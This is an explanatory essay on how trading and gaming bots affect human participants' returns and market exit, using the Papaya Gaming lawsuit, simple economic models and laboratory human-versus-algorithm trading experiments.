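# When trading bots crowd out people: falling human returns, exit from the market, and what happens to those who stay

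## What it means for bots to fill a market

A bot, or automated agent, is software that decides on and places orders, bets or bids without a person approving each one. Bots play online poker, quote prices on stock exchanges, bid in auctions and bet on elections alongside people. In some of these markets, they place most of the orders. People often cannot tell when they are trading with a bot.

Papaya Gaming runs cash tournaments in phone games such as solitaire and bingo. A player pays an entry fee, plays a round and wins a prize if the score beats enough of the other entrants. From 2019 until at least November 2023, Papaya entered bots in its tournaments. Its "liquidity bots" took empty places so that a tournament would finish quickly. In other tournaments every opponent was a "tailored bot", whose score Papaya set so that the customer would win, lose or finish at a chosen rank. Some time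 between 2021 and 2023, a customer asked whether every opponent was a real player, and Papaya replied that it did not use bots or computer players. Judge Cote (2025) records this exchange among more than 200 such denials in *Skillz Platform Inc. v. Papaya Gaming, Ltd*, a rival company's suit for false advertising.

A jury found against Papaya in 2026. The legal scholar Tushnet (2026) summarises the judgment in *false advertising in online games leads to over $700 million award*. The judgment reads the trial evidence in the light most favourable to Skillz. Between 2021 and 2024, the participants included more than 13 million bots and about 11 million people. Papaya advertised $6.7 billion in prizes but paid customers roughly $2 billion; the rest went to usernames with no real person behind them. Papaya's experts had argued that people won more prize money in total because of the bots. The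 argument has some basis, since bots pay no entry fee, and when a customer beat a table of bots the company had to fund most of the prize itself. The court awarded Skillz $719 million, and Papaya told reporters it was considering an appeal, according to GamesBeat's *Skillz (now Firy) wins $719M judgment against Papaya Gaming*.

As bots spread through a market, people's returns and the number of people taking part need not move together. Papaya's revenue rose from $163 million to $461 million in two years while bots filled its tournaments, so people were spending more there, whatever their results. Online auctions show something close to the reverse. *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on groups that mix people and software, reports that first-time bidders who lose to sniping programs, which bid in the last moments of an auction, become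 less likely to bid again, although sniping saves its users little or nothing.

### Where the money comes from

In poker, and in betting where people take both sides, players can win only from one another. The venue takes a fee from each pot or trade, which poker players call the rake. Mazur, in *Poker Bots*, gives the small case of a two-player game that costs $11 to enter plus a 50-cent fee. The winner gains $10.50, the loser is down $11.50, and the pair together are $1 poorer. More generally, let H be what all the people in such a market win after fees, B what all the bots win after fees, and F the total of the fees. Then

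H + B + F = 0, so H = −(F + B).

If the bots only break even after fees, the people as a group are paying everyone's fees, including the bots'. Any profit the bots make beyond that adds to the people's losses.

The fee alone is large enough to matter. For *Beyond Chance?*, Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder (2015) bought a year of records from a major poker site, covering about 611,000 accounts. Before the site's fee, called the rake, the average result was zero, because every dollar one player won was lost by another. The site took 5% of most pots, up to a cap, which left the average account down 49 big blinds over 746 hands (the big blind is a forced opening bet, here between $0.25 and $10). The rake reduced the share of accounts that finished ahead from 37.5% to 32%, turning about one winner in seven into a loser, or slightly fewer after counting bonuses and refunds to players.

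Stock exchanges use an order book, a running list of offers to buy and sell. A maker posts an order that waits in the book, and a taker accepts a waiting order at once. Suppose the best prices available to a taker are $9.98 to sell a share and $10.02 to buy one. The four-cent gap is the spread. Anyone who buys a share and immediately sells it loses four cents, which the makers earn. Makers need some of it to cover adverse selection, the loss from trading with people or programs that know more or react faster. Harris (2015) points out in *Trading and Electronic Markets* that dealers widen their spreads to recover from all traders what they lose to the well-informed ones. Exchanges also charge fees, and some charge takers more and pass part of the money to makers as a rebate.

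Harris calls this a zero-sum game too, and a negative-sum one after costs, but only when each investor is measured against the market index, since one investor can beat the average only if another falls short of it. Shares also pay dividends and may rise in price. If G is that gain, the sum for all holders becomes H + B + F = G, so people and bots can both gain. If shares return 7% in a year and trading costs a saver 0.2%, the saver is 6.8% up, even if every trade was with a bot that made money. A bot that cuts the cost to 0.1% raises the saver's return to 6.9%. People also trade, as Harris notes, to move money from one part of life to another or to pass a risk to someone else, and they can be glad of a trade that loses a little on average.

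In prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, people buy shares in the answer to a question. These markets have an order book, but as in poker, one player's winnings come from other players' losses. *How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026), by the blockchain-data company Bitquery, explains that a share pays a dollar if its answer proves right and nothing otherwise. A buyer at 60 cents therefore faces someone who has paid 40 cents for the opposite answer, and together they get back the dollar they put in, less fees. Traders still benefit from a narrow spread, but there is no G.

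People differ in how much loss they will accept. A recreational participant takes part at least partly for enjoyment and accepts some expected loss. A regular is skilled and takes part for profit. In *Gambling as Work*, a survey of German poker players, 73% called themselves hobby players, 25% semi-professional and 2% professional. The hobby players spent about 12 hours a week on poker and the rest about 28. Twelve hours is a lot for a hobby, so the survey probably reached mostly keen players. The stock market has recreational participants too. *Gambling and financial markets a comparison from a regulatory perspective* (Weidner, 2022) cites research suggesting that many private investors trade mainly for the thrill. When returns fall a little, a regular who was barely making a profit loses the reason to play, while a recreational player who was already losing may hardly notice.

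### Four roles for a bot

The word "bot" covers programs that do quite different things to the people around them.

- A better player wins money for its owner from everyone weaker at the table, regulars included.
- A faster taker hurts makers by accepting their out-of-date prices, and hurts other takers through the wider spreads that makers then charge.
- A cheaper maker helps takers by narrowing the spread, and hurts the human makers it undercuts.
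- A filler of empty seats helps the venue and the people who would otherwise wait for a game, so long as it does not also play to win or follow a script.

Most people picture a bot as a better player. Bloomberg's *The Geniuses Who Invented the World's Best Poker Bots* (2024) describes a Russian poker professional, known online as Feruell, who lost about $20,000 in a few hundred hands to a man he had taken for a braggart. He came to suspect that a bot was involved, though nobody proved it.

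On stock exchanges the maker and the taker matter more. Aldridge (2026) writes in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* that fast automated firms had taken over market making on most venues by the late 2000s, and early studies found that algorithmic trading had narrowed spreads. According to the same survey, the faster taker profits when public news changes what a share is worth. All waiting orders go stale at the same moment, and the first trader to reach the exchange can "snipe" them before their makers withdraw them. Harris remarks that electronic traders only need to be faster than their competitors.

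The same bot can keep a market active and beat the people in it. Bloomberg's reporter found private poker clubs that invited bots in because customers leave when they log on and see empty tables. Those bots kept games going at quiet hours, but they also tended to win. Papaya's liquidity bots took up a place and its tailored bots decided the result, though the two looked alike to the customer.

### How full is full?

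A market is saturated when bots account for most of its activity. Activity can be measured by accounts, trades, money or profit, and the choice of measure can change whether a market counts as saturated. Suppose 990 people and 10 bots bet against each other in a market for a day at even odds. The bots place many small bets, and the people place a few larger ones.

| Measure | People | Bots | Bots' share |
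|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 990 | 10 | 1% |
| Trades placed | 10,000 | 40,000 | 80% |
| Money staked | $500,000 | $300,000 | 37.5% |
| Profit of accounts that finished ahead, before fees | $21,000 | $9,000 | 30% |

This market looks saturated with bots if we count trades, but almost free of them if we count accounts. The bots' share of profit also depends on how profit is counted. Suppose the people who lost money lost $27,000 in total and the losing bots lost $3,000. The people as a group are then down $6,000 and the bots are up $6,000, so the bots have 30% of the winners' profit but all of the net gain. A fee of 1% of stakes costs the people another $5,000 and the bots $3,000. The people end the day down $11,000 on $500,000 staked, a return of −2.2%, and nearly half of that loss went to the venue.

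The table doesn't show the share of people's money that is bet against bots, which a person deciding whether to play would want to know. If the ten bots never bet against each other, their $300,000 is matched against $300,000 of the people's money, or 60% of it. If the bots bet mostly among themselves, little of the people's money is bet against them, yet every line of the table except the last could stay the same.

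Real markets have gaps as wide as the one in the invented example. On Polymarket, Bitquery attributes more than 60% of trades, but less than 30% of the money, to about 0.5% of accounts. Papaya's bots made up a little over half of the participants and took about 70% of the advertised prize money.

### Telling a bot from a person

Papaya's figures are unusual because the company ran the bots itself and a lawsuit opened its records. Elsewhere, researchers have to infer bots from behaviour, after deciding what counts as one. Official definitions of algorithmic trading do not quite match the everyday idea of a bot. The British regulator's entry, the FCA Handbook's *algorithmic trading*, requires a computer algorithm to set details such as an order's timing, price or quantity, with limited or no human intervention. The European Union's definition is wider. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA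 supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026), trading can count as algorithmic even if a human intervenes, provided an algorithm determines any one parameter of the order for a purpose other than routing or post-trade processing. A trader who clicks to approve a price chosen by software is therefore an algorithmic trader in the EU, but the software is not a bot in the sense used here.

Bitquery counts a Polymarket account as machine-run if, in some month, it placed orders in all 24 hours of at least one day and typically waited less than a minute between orders. Few people could do that by hand, so the test should rarely mistake human trading for a bot's, though it might do so when a team works in shifts. It misses bots that stop at night or act slowly. The count is also sensitive to small changes in the test. When Bitquery timed completed trades instead of orders, over a third more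 accounts qualified, and some of them may have belonged to people whose large waiting orders kept filling while they slept.

Joshua Della Vedova, a finance researcher at the University of San Diego, uses a looser rule. He counts an account as a bot if it averages at least 50 trades per active day or makes 1,000 trades in all, according to The Edge Singapore. By that rule, bots were 5% of Polymarket accounts, according to BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds*. That is ten times Bitquery's share, though the two counts cover different periods. But a busy person can also reach 1,000 trades. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Polymarket users placed fewer than 100 trades* found that 11% of nearly 12,000 accounts did so within six weeks in 2026, and some of them will have had help from tools that aren't fully automated. Dune's *Polymarket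 fast markets* describes chat tools that let a user pick whether bitcoin will go up or down and place the bet with one tap. The resulting small, rapid trades look the same as fully automated ones.

Stock-market researchers met the problem years earlier. Bouveret, Guillaumie and Aparicio Roqueiro (2014), in *High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets*, measured high-frequency trading, the fastest automated kind, in two ways on a sample of 100 European stocks. Firms that mainly did this kind of trading accounted for 24% of the value traded, while a count based on how briefly orders lasted gave 43%, as Mondo Visione's *ESMA Report Looks Into Extent Of HFT Activity In EU Equity Markets* (2014) reported. The lower figure leaves out investment banks that do high-frequency trading alongside other business, and the higher one probably includes some trading that isn't high-frequency.

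The number of Polymarket accounts is an uncertain measure of the number of traders. Each account is a wallet, and *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that one person may use several wallets and several people may share one. Some blockchain addresses only submit other people's orders. Bitquery found that Polymarket's sending addresses averaged 595 transactions in a day, a bot-like rate, because a small cluster of them submits trades for users.

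These errors can distort the returns that researchers report for people. Heavy trading is the most common sign of a bot, but the heaviest human traders also tend to be the best. Potter van Loon and colleagues found that poker results improved with the number of hands played, and that the most active 1% of accounts played 58.5% of all hands. On Kalshi, *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) finds the highest returns among the 0.2% of users with more than 5,000 trades, who may be running algorithms or just watching the market all day. A test that mistakes such people for bots understates human returns, while one that counts slow, profitable bots as people overstates them.

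## How human returns fall as bots spread, and when exit feeds on itself

### People, bots and the fee

Consider a betting market where everyone stakes the same amount and meets opponents at random. The venue takes a fee f from each player, as a share of the stake. Bots have an edge e over people, so before fees a bot wins e per unit staked from its average human opponent. Two people have no edge over each other, and neither do two bots. If bots place a share b of all stakes, then

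human return = −f − be

bot return = (1 − b)e − f.

Everyone pays the fee. A person meets a bot a fraction b of the time and loses e on average, while a bot earns its edge only when it meets a person. This model is an illustration with invented numbers, and it doesn't describe any particular market. With a fee of 2% and an edge of 5%, it gives these returns:

| Bots' share of stakes | Human return | Bot return |
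|---|---|---|
| 0% | −2% | +3% (for the first bot to arrive) |
| 20% | −3% | +2% |
| 50% | −4.5% | +0.5% |
| 80% | −6% | −1% |

Each new bot lowers returns for people and also for the other bots, which then trade against people less often. Owners stop adding bots when the bot return reaches zero, at b = 1 − f/e, which is 60% here. People then lose exactly 5% of their stakes, the same as the bots' edge. Because the bots only break even, people's losses cover everyone's fees. The venue takes 2% of all stakes and people place 40% of them, so people lose 2% / 0.4 = 5%.

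If the venue raises its fee to 3%, bots stop spreading when they make up 40% of stakes, but people still lose 5%. They now pay 3% to the venue and lose 2% to the bots, instead of 2% to the venue and 3% to the bots. A 5% fee would keep bots out altogether, and people would lose the whole 5% to the venue.

A cost that only bots bear, by contrast, reduces what people lose. If running a bot costs c per unit staked, bots stop spreading at b = 1 − (f + c)/e and people lose e − c. With the original 2% fee and a bot cost of 1%, bots again stop at 40%, but the human loss falls to 4%. A fee on takers alone, such as Polymarket's, acts more like a bot-only cost when bots do more of the taking.

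The bots' edge may also shrink as they spread. *The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from stock markets that the language model GPT-4 could predict returns from company news, but that this predictability declined as more traders adopted such models. If the bots' edge shrinks in this way, people also lose less to them.

### When people leave

The figures so far assume that nobody leaves. Suppose instead that 1,000 people might play, and that the largest loss each will tolerate is spread evenly between 0 and 10% of their stakes. Without bots the loss is 2%, so 800 people play. At the bots' break-even point the loss is 5%, so 500 people play. Bots then make up 60% of the market, equivalent to 750 players. The market has grown from 800 players to the equivalent of 1,250, even though 300 of the original 800 people have left, and the venue collects over 50%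 more in fees.

Exit stops there because owners also withdraw bots that lose money. If another 100 people left, the bots' share would rise above 60% and the bots would lose money. Their owners would then withdraw some of them until the human loss was back at 5%. Even if no bots left, a person who met only bots would lose 7%, and 300 of the 1,000 people would stay because they tolerate that loss.

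The result depends on how tolerance for losses varies from person to person. If everyone accepted a loss of up to 4%, nobody would leave until bots' share of stakes passed 40%, and then everyone would. The bots' owners would have no reason to stop adding bots before that point, since at 40% their bots would still be earning 1%.

Many markets also have regulars, who profit from recreational players and may lose to bots. Suppose a market has equal numbers of regulars and recreational players, the fee is still 2%, and regulars beat recreational players by 8%. An equal number of bots then joins, beating recreational players by 12% and regulars by 4%.

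| Who is in the market | Recreational players | Regulars | Bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recreational players and regulars | −6% | +2% | |
| All three in equal numbers | −8.67% | −0.67% | +3.33% |
| Recreational players and bots | −8% | | +4% |
| Bots alone | | | −2% |

The regulars leave once they are losing. This slightly reduces the recreational players' losses, because the regulars had been beating them too. But the recreational players still lose 8%, and if they tolerate only 7%, they also leave. Only bots remain, paying the fee to play each other. The regulars can't profitably return, since they would lose 4% in a market shared equally with bots.

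In that example, the bots' arrival alone drove both groups out. In unravelling, exit feeds on itself because each departure increases the losses of those who remain. Suppose the regulars have gone, leaving 100 recreational players and 100 bots, and the largest loss each player will accept is spread evenly between 7% and 9%. At a loss of 8%, half the players leave. Bots are now two-thirds of the market, so the remaining 50 people lose 10%, more than any of them will accept. Those 50 would have stayed if the first 50 had. The bots still earn 2% with only 50 people left, so their owners have no reason to withdraw any before those people leave too.

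### Lemons and spreads

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the classic account of such a collapse, using the example of used cars. Sellers know how good their cars are and buyers do not, so every car has to sell at the same price. Suppose the cars' values to their owners are evenly spread from $0 to $2,000, and each car is worth 50% more to buyers. At a price of $2,000, every owner would sell. The average car would be worth $1,000 to its owner and $1,500 to a buyer, so nobody would pay $2,000. At $1,500, the owners of the best cars withdraw, and the average remaining car is worth only $1,125 to a buyer. Each price cut removes the best cars still on offer, and buyers would not pay any price above zero. If neither side knew the quality of a particular car, the cars would sell.

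Akerlof applied the argument to health insurance for older people. When an insurer raises its price, the healthiest customers drop out first, and those who remain cost more to cover. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) describes the same danger on crypto derivatives exchanges. If an exchange shares out losses without regard to how much risk each trader took, cautious traders subsidise reckless ones. When the cautious traders leave, the average risk rises for everyone else.

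A harmless opponent is valuable in a market with bots, but people cannot identify one. The people who enjoy or need the trade least leave first. They are no better or worse as opponents than the people who stay, but each departure raises the chance that those who remain will meet a bot.

Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, modeled how a market maker sets prices when some traders, called informed, know more than it does about what the asset is worth. The rest trade for other reasons. Competition forces the maker to set prices at which it expects to break even. Informed traders don't need private information, because skill at reading public news is enough. By extension, so is reading the news a few milliseconds early, which is the basis of latency arbitrage.

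Suppose a contract will pay $1 or nothing, at even odds, and 10 of 100 traders know which. The other 90 are as likely to buy as to sell. If the contract is going to pay, the 10 informed traders buy along with 45 of the others, making 55 buyers. If it isn't, the informed traders sell, leaving only 45 buyers. So when someone buys, the odds that the contract will pay are 55 to 45, and the market maker has to charge 55 cents to break even. By the same reasoning, it can offer a seller only 45 cents.

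If a share m of traders is informed, the maker sells at (1 + m)/2 and buys at (1 − m)/2. The spread is m, and an uninformed trader loses m/2 on each trade. With 100 traders and m at 10%, the maker gains 5 cents from each of the 90 uninformed traders and loses 45 cents to each of the 10 informed ones, so its $4.50 gain offsets its $4.50 loss.

Exit by uninformed traders raises m. Suppose there are 900 uninformed traders and 100 informed ones. Each uninformed trader gets some benefit from trading besides profit, and these benefits are spread evenly between 0 and 10 cents a contract. Those whose benefit is smaller than the cost leave, and the maker then resets its prices for the traders who remain.

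| Uninformed traders | Informed share | Cost per trade to an uninformed trader |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 10% | 5 cents |
| 450 | 18% | 9.1 cents |
| 82 | 55% | 27.5 cents |
| 0 | | |

If the benefits run from 0 to 20 cents instead, exit stops with about 560 uninformed traders paying 7.6 cents each. But if a scandal or an outage cut their number below about 240, the cost would be too high for those who had left to return, and the remaining uninformed traders would leave too.

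Glosten and Milgrom give an example in which a stock is worth either $1 or $11. If insiders make up 30% of traders, there may be no price at which the market maker can sell without expecting a loss, depending on how likely the higher value is. A closed market also tends to stay closed, because trading reveals the insiders' information to everyone else. Without it, the information gap remains until the news comes out some other way. Glosten and Milgrom point out that a market maker with some monopoly power could keep the market open by accepting losses on some trades and making them up on others.

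They also describe a case in which the market cannot close. If uninformed traders will trade at any price, the maker can always widen the spread enough to break even, though those traders pay heavily. Informed trading also has a benefit that the table leaves out. In their calculations, doubling the share of insiders from 10% to 20% roughly doubles the spread at first, but prices absorb the insiders' information in about a quarter of the time, after which the spread is close to zero. In a simulation in *Market Informedness and Market-Maker Profitability* (2026), makers' profits tended to rise as the market became better informed, and adverse selection cost them most when prices were far from the asset's true value.

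The motives of informed traders matter as well as their number. According to *Insiders, Outsiders, and Market Breakdowns* (Bhattacharya and Spiegel, 1991), outsiders refuse to trade when an insider's wish to profit from information outweighs the insider's wish to hedge, or reduce a risk. A farmer who sells wheat futures may know that the harvest will be large, but may also just want a guaranteed price, so a buyer can still accept the trade. A bot that trades only when it has spotted a mispricing has no hedging motive to reassure the other side.

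### Why someone must want more than profit

People who only want to profit from one another may have no reason to trade at all. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, considered traders who have already made all the exchanges that suit their needs and then receive private information. They proved that the information gives these traders no reason to trade again if they agree on how to interpret evidence, none of them likes risk for its own sake, and it is common knowledge that any trade suits everyone involved. Common knowledge means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

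An opponent's willingness to bet suggests that one's own chances are worse than they seemed. In one example, two people receive different clues about an event, and each concludes from the clue alone that they have two chances in three of winning an even bet. Both accept if they are naive, but if they are fully rational, each asks what the other would have to know to accept. Some clues would make the other person refuse, so acceptance rules those clues out. Following this reasoning to its end, they find that the bet can go ahead only if their chances are equal. Anyone who dislikes risk even slightly will then decline, and a small fee would have the same effect.

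Real people do bet on their opinions, so they don't all reason like this. But the theorem shows that a lasting market needs some people who are saving, hedging, enjoying the game or making a mistake. Their money pays the fees and the winners, and their benefit from trading, or their tolerance for loss, limits how much the others can take. Glosten and Milgrom gave their uninformed traders different personal needs for this reason. A market of bots that all trade only for profit, and all know it, should have no trade.

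### When bots make trading cheaper

The prediction may reverse when bots are makers, rather than the opponents or informed takers considered so far. *Automated Liquidity Provision and the Demise of Traditional Market Making* (Gerig and Michayluk, 2018) extends Glosten and Milgrom's model to several related shares. Each human maker watches the orders in one share, while an automated maker watches the orders in all of them.

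The worked example has two shares, each of which will end up worth $49 or $51. They move in the same direction 90% of the time, and half of all orders come from informed traders. Without competition from the bot, a human market maker charges every buyer $50.50. The bot checks orders for the other share before setting its price. If someone is selling that share at the same moment, the two customers are trading in opposite directions, so they are less likely to be informed, and the bot charges only about $50.13. If someone is buying it, the bot charges $50.75.

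The bot undercuts the human maker's price on the safer orders and leaves the riskier ones to the human maker, who has to raise the price to $50.75 to break even and ends up with 30% of the trades. Uninformed traders do better, as their average spread falls from $1 to 87.5 cents, while informed traders now pay $1.125.

The average spread over all trades is still $1 at this stage. Gerig and Michayluk then let uninformed traders trade more often when trading costs them less. More of them join, the informed share falls, and spreads narrow for everyone. This is the reverse of unravelling, because each trader who joins improves the terms for the next.

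The result depends on competition. The automated maker in the model makes no profit, so its customers get all the benefit of its better pricing. A single dominant bot could keep much of that benefit. Gerig and Michayluk expect real firms to earn enough to stay in business and to sometimes act as takers.

Makers have costs too. Let k be the amount per trade that a maker needs for equipment, wages, risk and profit. For the contract that pays $1 or nothing, the cost to an uninformed trader becomes

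cost = m/2 + k.

Suppose human makers need k = 3 cents a trade and m = 4% of traders are informed. The cost is 5 cents. Bots then replace the human makers and compete k down to 1 cent, while other bots raise m to 6%. The cost falls to 4 cents, even though people face more informed traders. If m had reached 10%, the cost would have risen to 6 cents. People gain whenever the fall in k, in cents, is larger than half the rise in m, in percentage points. The bots' total share of trading isn't enough to tell whether people gain, because it combines the bots that lower k with the bots that raise m.

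### Fast and slow traders

*Equilibrium Fast Trading* (Biais, Foucault and Moinas, 2015) models both a benefit and a harm of speed. Fast institutions are more likely to find someone to trade with, which helps everyone who wants to trade. They also see news first, which worsens prices for slow traders. These are smaller firms, not individuals, but the same logic applies to anyone who reacts late. The formulas below come from a draft of the paper, *Equilibrium High Frequency Trading* (Biais, Foucault and Moinas, 2011).

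Suppose that news will move a share by $1 up or down. Institutions have private reasons to own it or be rid of it, such as tax or hedging, worth 60 cents. Fast institutions always find a trading partner, and slow ones do so 80% of the time. Putting these invented values into the formulas gives the following average gains, before the cost of the fast technology:

| Share of institutions that are fast | Gain to a slow institution | Gain to a fast institution |
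|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48 cents | $1.00 (for the first to become fast) |
| 20% | 29 cents | 76 cents |
| 40% | 16 cents | 60 cents |
| 60% | 9 cents | 56 cents |
| 80% | 0 | 30 cents |

When the share of fast institutions passes 71%, the slow ones all stop trading at once, and the proportion of institutions that trade drops from 59% to 35%. In the simple betting model, a person in a market full of bots lost a steady 7%. Slow institutions in this model do not lose money on average, because they can refuse a bad price, but they give up worthwhile trades.

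The fast institutions can lose out too. If everyone is fast, each gains 30 cents, compared with 48 cents when everyone is slow. Yet any one institution in an all-slow market could roughly double its gain by becoming fast, so they can all end up fast and worse off, even if the technology is free. In *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026), a theoretical model of AI trading, more firms likewise adopt AI than would be best for the market as a whole.

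Slow traders can also disappear well below the 71% mark if makers expect them to. If makers believe that only fast traders with good news are buying, they charge what the share will be worth once the news is out. Slow traders refuse to pay that much, so only fast traders buy, as the makers expected. The 900 traders in the earlier example faced a similar trap once their number fell below 240. Biais and colleagues find that everyone is better off in an equilibrium where slow traders take part, whenever one exists, but the model doesn't guarantee that the market will reach it.

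Speed can also be harmless in the same model. If the private reasons for trading are worth more than the news, for example $1.20 against $1, there is an equilibrium in which everyone trades at a fair price. Speed then only helps institutions find each other, and trading volume rises.

In the published version, Biais and colleagues find that banning fast traders everywhere is worse than offering two kinds of market, one that admits them and one that doesn't. A single market with a tax on investment in speed is better still. This fits the simple betting model, where a cost on bots alone reduced the human loss, while a fee on everyone left it at 5%.

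### What decides between the outcomes

Exit dies out if each departure drives away, on average, less than one other person. In the market that settled at about 560 uninformed traders, each departure raises the cost enough to drive away about half a person more. At 240, each departure drives away about two more, and the market empties. Each departure drives away more people when many are close to the lowest return they will accept, or when few are left to share the cost of the informed traders. People who stay are therefore safer among savers and hedgers whose needs vary widely than among regulars, who all have much the same limit, a return of zero.

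Bots can slow the process by leaving, but only if they lose money when people become scarce. In the betting model they did, because they often bet against each other. If their owners could recognise and avoid other bots, each bot would earn 3% (its edge minus the fee), however many bots there were. Owners would keep adding bots until every person faced one, and the human loss would reach 7%.

Separating people from bots protects the people who are moved, at some risk to those who stay. Akerlof noted that merchants who can judge and guarantee a car's quality profit by making possible sales that would otherwise fail. A broker who can pick out uninformed customers is in a similar position. Suppose a broker moves half of the 900 uninformed traders to a venue that informed traders can't reach. Those traders now pay only the maker's costs, k. The 450 left behind trade in a market where the informed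 share has risen from 10% to 18%, which raises their adverse selection cost from 5 cents a trade to 9.1.

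## Laboratory markets: people and trading programs under controlled conditions

In the previous section's models, both the existence and the size of bots' edge over people are assumptions. Researchers can measure that edge in laboratory experiments. They decide how many bots take part, know which trades the bots made, and choose what to tell the human participants. They can also run the same market with and without bots, which is impossible on a real exchange.

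### Vernon Smith's market

Most of these experiments copy a design that the economist Vernon Smith published in 1962. Foresight's *Studies of interactions between human traders and Algorithmic Trading Systems*, a 2011 review for the British government, describes how it worked. Smith divided a group of students into buyers and sellers of an item with no real value. He privately told each seller the lowest price they could accept and each buyer the highest price they could pay. The students then traded in a continuous double auction, in which anyone can make or accept an offer at any time, as on an exchange with an order book. Each "trading day" lasted five to ten minutes, and Smith then handed out fresh goods and money for the next one.

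A trader's profit is the difference between the price and that trader's own limit. In Foresight's example, a buyer who can pay up to $1.50 meets a seller who can accept as little as 20 cents. If they trade at $1, the buyer makes 50 cents and the seller makes 80 cents. Any other price between their limits would divide the same $1.30 differently. Unlike poker, a Smith market is therefore not zero-sum. Traders who get a bad price lose profit to someone else, but nobody benefits when they miss a good trade.

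Researchers measure a trader's efficiency by dividing their profit by what they would have made if everyone had traded at the equilibrium price, where supply matches demand. If the equilibrium price in the example is 90 cents, the buyer would make 60 cents and the seller 70 cents. If they trade at $1 instead, the buyer's efficiency is 83% and the seller's is 114%. The market as a whole cannot exceed 100%, so one group can do so only at another's expense.

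According to Cartlidge and Cliff (2018), in *Modelling complex financial markets using real-time human-agent trading experiments*, Smith's students as a group typically earned very close to 100% of the possible profit after a couple of trading days. In 1993, Gode and Sunder got similar totals from programs that named prices at random, with the single restriction that they could not trade at a loss. Random pricing turned out to fail in some kinds of market. Where it works, good trades get made mostly because of the auction's rules, and a trader's skill mainly affects who gets the profit.

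### IBM's experiment

Das, Hanson and colleagues at IBM were the first to put people and bots in the same continuous double auction. Their paper, *Agent-human interactions in the continuous double auction* (2001), reports that the bots consistently made significantly more than the people. Each of the six sessions had equal numbers of people and bots, and all the bots in a session used the same pricing rule, either ZIP or GD. ZIP adjusts the bot's profit margin in response to recent trades, while GD uses recent orders to estimate how likely each possible price is to be accepted.

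IBM slowed the bots down so that people had a chance to trade with them. In five sessions, each bot paused for about a second between actions unless a new order or trade ended the pause early. In the sixth, the pause was about five seconds, and only a trade could end it early. People did worse than the bots in all six sessions.

According to Foresight, people's efficiency averaged 87.6% and the bots' averaged 102.6%, which puts the market as a whole at about 95%. Das and colleagues had not expected such a gap, because markets of only people or only bots had come close to 100% in earlier experiments. Prices also stayed far from equilibrium, which they had not expected. People fell about 12 points short of the benchmark and bots finished less than 3 points above it, so most of the profit that people missed went to nobody.

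### The gap with better bots

IBM's result made news around the world, but nobody repeated the experiment for almost ten years. De Luca and Cliff (2011), in *Human-Agent Auction Interactions*, ran nine half-hour sessions at the University of Bristol, each with six people and six bots. None of the people had traded electronically for a living. Each received £20, and the two who made the most in each session received a bonus. Every bot had the same price limits as one of the people, so both groups had the same opportunities.

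De Luca and Cliff tested ZIP and two newer rules. GDX is a version of GD that also considers whether to save a unit for a later trade. AA, short for "adaptive aggressive", gives up some profit on a trade when it needs a better chance of making one. The bots earned 20% more than the people on average, but the gap varied with the rule:

| Bots' rule | People's efficiency | Bots' efficiency | Bots' extra profit over people | Efficiency of the whole market |
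|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZIP | 94.1% | 101.4% | 9% | 97.8% |
| GDX | 86.6% | 104.0% | 23% | 95.4% |
| AA | 86.7% | 107.8% | 27% | 97.8% |

Overall market efficiency was the same with ZIP and AA bots, so it does not show that people did much worse with AA. With AA, people fell 13.3 points short of the benchmark and the bots gained 7.8 points, more than half of the people's shortfall. With ZIP, people fell 5.9 points short and the bots gained 1.4.

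Bots took part in all nine sessions, so the experiment does not show what the same people would have earned without them. The comparison with a human-only market relies on Smith's results and others like them.

People also lost money to other people. In four of the nine sessions, the six most successful traders were all buyers or all sellers, and in four more, five of the six were on the same side. When prices started low, human sellers undercut one another, and the bots followed the falling prices. Buyers then did well and sellers did badly, whether they were people or bots. One human seller deliberately waited for prices to recover, but the others kept selling cheaply, and most of the good buyers had gone by the time this seller started trading.

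### When people came out ahead

In Smith's design, everyone receives new goods or money at the same moment, so quick traders can take the best deals immediately. Foresight's reviewers, who included De Luca and Cliff, ran ten sessions of their own in which each trader received a new order about every 30 seconds. These staggered orders are closer to a real market, where buyers and sellers arrive at different times. Postgraduate students took part in six of the sessions and finance professionals in the other four. Each session again had six people trading against six bots.

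This time people did better than the bots. Their efficiency averaged 95%, against 90% for the bots, a statistically significant difference. The bots earned more in only one of the five set-ups that Foresight tested, and then only slightly. People also did better in the two sessions where bots acted only once every ten seconds.

The bots in these sessions were mostly takers and tended to trade soon after receiving an order, while people were more often makers. Trading early is profitable when good deals disappear quickly, but here traders had time to wait for a better price.

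Some of the bots also traded too hastily because of a software fault. *Why Robots Failed* (De Luca, 2015) recounts how Cartlidge and Cliff discovered that the AA bots accepted the best available price whenever the spread fell below 15% of the price, rather than the 1% specified by the rule's inventor. After Cartlidge and Cliff corrected the threshold, the bots beat people again.

De Luca suspected that the bots had another handicap, because they could work on only one order at a time while people could work on several. To test both explanations, De Luca ran 24 ten-minute sessions with 24 economics students in Spain. The table shows which group made more profit and by how much, as a percentage of the two groups' average.

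| | Bots accept at a 1% spread | Bots accept at a 15% spread |
|---|---|---|
| Bots work on one order at a time | Bots ahead by 3.4% | People ahead by 18.4% |
| Bots work on several orders | Bots ahead by 3.6% | People ahead by 1.8% |

Only the people's 18.4% lead and the bots' 3.6% lead were statistically significant at the 5% level. The six sessions in each cell seem to have used the same six students, so some of the differences between cells may come from differences between the students.

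Even with both handicaps removed, the bots' lead was under 4%, compared with 20% in De Luca and Cliff's earlier sessions. The slower arrival of orders may explain much of the difference. A bot's edge over people therefore depends partly on the market, and one badly chosen setting can turn it into a loss.

### Fast bots trade with each other

In De Luca and Cliff's nine sessions, 35% of trades were between a person and a bot. With equal numbers of each, random matching would have given 50%. The bots were quicker than people to take the most profitable trades at the start of a round, and often made them with other bots.

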